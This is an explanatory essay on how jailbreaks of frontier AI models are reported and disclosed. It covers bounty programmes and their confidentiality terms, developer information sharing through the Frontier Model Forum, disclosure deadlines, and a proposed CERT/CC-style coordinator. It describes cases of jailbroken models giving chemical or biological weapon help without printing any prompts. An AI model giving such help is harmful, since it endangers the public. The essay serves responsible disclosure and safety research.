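The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on their safety practices. Its "Risk Assessment" grade covers tests for dangerous capabilities, uplift trials, outside review, pre-release testing and bug bounties. A panel of seven experts gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed.

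These grades are evidence of how companies test and what they disclose, but only weak evidence of how hard their models are to jailbreak. Google DeepMind got the same grade as Anthropic and OpenAI, although its Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse than their models in FAR.AI's tests. The panel also considered evidence only through June 3, six days before Fable 5's release, so the grades don't reflect anything Anthropic changed after the dispute.

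### Where an outsider can send a jailbreak

Someone who discovers a jailbreak first has to find a person at the company who will read the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe very different arrangements for this as of August 2026.

| Route | Who can use it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks | Researchers whom the company accepts | A confidentiality agreement, with no outside disclosure unless the company consents |
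| Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | No payment or confidentiality agreement; researchers coordinate publication with Anthropic and may tell other affected developers |
| Google's in-product feedback | Any user | No way to describe the technique and no guaranteed response |
| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Anyone | Model problems fall outside its bounty programme |

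Anthropic runs the cyber programme through HackerOne. Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise its terms and attribute them to outside pressure after the government's intervention over Fable. They may be right, but the terms could also reflect how software flaws differ from weapon recipes. Software companies have decades of experience publishing flaws after fixing them, whereas no patch can protect people from a published recipe for a weapon.

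Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta explicitly exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Those programmes handle conventional security problems, such as theft of company data or access to other people's accounts. However, the Future of Life Institute says Meta's bug bounties cover catastrophic risks, and counts this as progress. Anyone reporting a jailbreak to Meta would need to check its current terms.

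Exclusion from these programmes can leave a dangerous finding without a response. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given detailed help with a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Another researcher posted *Gemini 3 Pro produced detailed hazardous-chemistry “safety curriculum” in Turkish* on Google's developer forum and asked where to report unsafe content, as opposed to a security flaw. The researcher withheld the transcript and offered to prepare a redacted case study.

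Amazon's report on Fable got a much faster response. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) described the repair about three weeks later. But few outsiders have Amazon's influence with Anthropic and the government. Even Gleave's FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release, has no guarantee that they will act on its findings.

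### What the confidentiality terms cover

The bounty agreements can restrict disclosure long after a repair. Anthropic's terms cover "even resolved" jailbreaks, and OpenAI's cover prompts, answers, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that the agreements don't clearly allow a researcher to tell a second developer about a jailbreak that also works on its model. If Larch's testers found such a jailbreak through a similar bounty, Larch's provider could repair its own model while its competitors' models remained vulnerable.

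Under older practice in software security, a company had a few months to fix a flaw before the finder could publish it. Meanwhile, the finder could still privately warn others affected. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, questions why anyone would sign a confidentiality agreement to tell a company about its own faults, perhaps without being paid.

Strict terms can also drive researchers away. Hacker News users mostly criticised OpenAI's bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, and one potential participant was reluctant to sign. Researchers who decline can publish their findings on social media or keep quiet. They could also sell their findings, a risk Anthropic has acknowledged. But forum comments are weak evidence of how many skilled testers stay away. Companies could provide better evidence by publishing how many accepted applicants refuse the terms.

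Developers do have good reasons for confidentiality.

- A full prompt lets an attacker skip the search, and a full answer may be dangerous even after the developer has blocked the prompt.
- A repair may cover only close variants. Larch's first repair stopped two encodings, but the attack still worked with two others, so publishing the "resolved" version would have given attackers a useful lead.
- Testers may learn how the safeguards work. Anthropic described its classifiers to participants in its first bounty, and it might share less if they could publish everything.

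Other motives are more self-interested. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside attacks, and a record of known weaknesses could help someone sue them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned about this effect of liability in 2024. They also note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill limiting liability for mass harm from advanced AI, though it later stopped supporting the bill. The testimony shows that OpenAI is concerned about liability, but not that any developer has ignored a report because of it.

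The good reasons for secrecy apply mainly to prompts, answers and details of the safeguards. They give little support for hiding that a jailbreak existed, which domain it affected or how long the repair took. Secrecy can also change a severity rating, because keeping a technique confidential lowers its discoverability score on Anthropic's draft scale. Secrecy does reduce the immediate danger, but it also means that a confidentiality agreement can make the same weakness look less severe.

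### Why outsiders need enough detail to check a claim

Withholding details causes problems when a jailbreak claim is already public. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model with prompts, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. Readers can't settle such a dispute without knowing what the model answered and whether it could have given the same answer to a plain request.

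Android Authority's *Google's Gemini 3 jailbroken in minutes, and the fallout is alarming* (2025) reported that Korean security researchers had broken Gemini 3 Pro in five minutes and obtained instructions for biological and chemical weapons. Gizbot pointed out that nobody could gauge the severity without the prompts or the test set-up. The team might have found a new technique in those five minutes or just applied one it already had, and the instructions might have been wrong.

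Publishing the prompts would have let other researchers check the claim, but it would also have let anyone try them on Gemini. The added danger depends on how easily attackers could find the technique themselves. FAR.AI estimated that a universal chemical-weapons jailbreak for Grok 4.5 would cost about $102 to find, so keeping one such jailbreak secret gives little protection against a determined attacker. Secrecy gives much more protection when experts need weeks to find a jailbreak that an attacker can use immediately.

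### Sharing among developers

Developers can give one another details that would be too dangerous to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's member companies signed an agreement to do so in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information the agreement covers: vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks; threats, such as who is attacking models and how; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

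Members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged collections of jailbreaks by February 2026, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum had set up legal and technical arrangements to keep the exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It also used the members' information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use requests about biology and cybersecurity, and planned a trial with companies outside the Forum.

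The Forum reports that the shared information helped members improve their safeguards. It doesn't report how many jailbreaks members exchanged or how quickly the recipients fixed them, so outsiders can't tell how much the sharing has improved safety. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the channel. A researcher who reports a jailbreak to one member has no public way to find out whether the others received it.

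### Proposals for an independent coordinator

Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to make four changes now.

1. Confidentiality agreements should protect full prompts and harmful answers but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline. They should also allow reports to governments and other affected developers.
2. Each developer should publish its severity rubric, and an independent expert should ideally hear appeals. If a developer overrules the expert, its leadership should have to approve this, and the decision should appear in published statistics.
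3. Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm. Some bounties run for only a month or two and cover very specific attacks.
4. Developers should routinely exchange jailbreak data and repair methods.

They want an independent organisation to run much of this process later. It would vet the people who submit jailbreaks, ask specialists to check the answers, and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. After developers have had a limited time to make repairs, it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund the developers support, and release statistics on each model.

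Their model is CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute that has handled reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. It contacts the affected companies, helps coordinate fixes and publishes advisories once the fixes are out, so no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely. In July 2026 a group from six US universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, open-source software that sends reports of AI vulnerabilities into CERT/CC's process.

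FLARE-AI could solve the problem of finding where to send a report, but it is at an early stage and developers don't have to take part. CERT/CC's experience is with software, so it would presumably need outside specialists to judge biological or chemical answers. A central collection of working jailbreaks would also be an attractive target for thieves. The organisation could reduce that risk by deleting full answers once specialists have graded them and limiting who can see the prompts.

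Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in these proposals, since both work with people who look for jailbreaks. Their most modest proposals are still hard to object to, because a developer could publish a rubric and acknowledge reports without revealing any prompts.

### Middle courses between publishing and secrecy

The Larch testers could write two versions of their report.

| Public version | Restricted version, for vetted recipients |
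|---|---|
| Model version, date, access level and safeguards in use | Exact prompts and settings |
| Broad type of technique and domain | The harmful requests |
| Nine requests, 180 attempts, three requests answered | Full record of every attempt |
| Specialists' grades and comparison with a free model | Complete answers and the specialists' notes |
| Date reported, date repaired and retest results | Variants that still work |

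Most readers could judge the claim from the public version if they trusted the testers. To check whether that trust is justified, a government institute or another vetted laboratory could repeat the test using the restricted version and publish whether it got the same result. The developer shouldn't be the only organisation that decides who counts as vetted, because it could then exclude its critics.

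A deadline adds pressure to repair the weakness, but it works less well when several companies have to act. Suppose the technique also works on two other imaginary models, Alder and Rowan. The testers tell all three providers on the same day and set a 90-day deadline. Larch's provider needs 20 days to make the repair, Alder's needs 60 and Rowan's needs 150. If the testers publish the prompts on day 90, anyone can use them against Rowan for the next 60 days. If they wait for Rowan, Larch's customers won't learn about the weakness until 130 days after Larch is repaired.

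The testers could publish the general type of technique and the results on day 90 and hold back the prompts until day 150. They would still have to decide whether to name Rowan, which would pressure its provider and warn customers but also tell attackers which model to try. A short extension probably makes sense if the fix is nearly ready. If the provider hasn't replied, the testers have a stronger case for naming Rowan without releasing the prompts.

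A deadline of this kind suits models that a provider can update. Downloaded copies of an open-weight model never receive the repair, and Struppek and colleagues warn that unskilled people can reuse the same prompt against them indefinitely. Skilled attackers can already remove such a model's refusals, so publishing the prompt mainly helps unskilled ones. Testers therefore have good reason to restrict the exact wording permanently. They can still publish the results promptly, so the developer can strengthen its next model and people deciding whether to use the current one know about the weakness.
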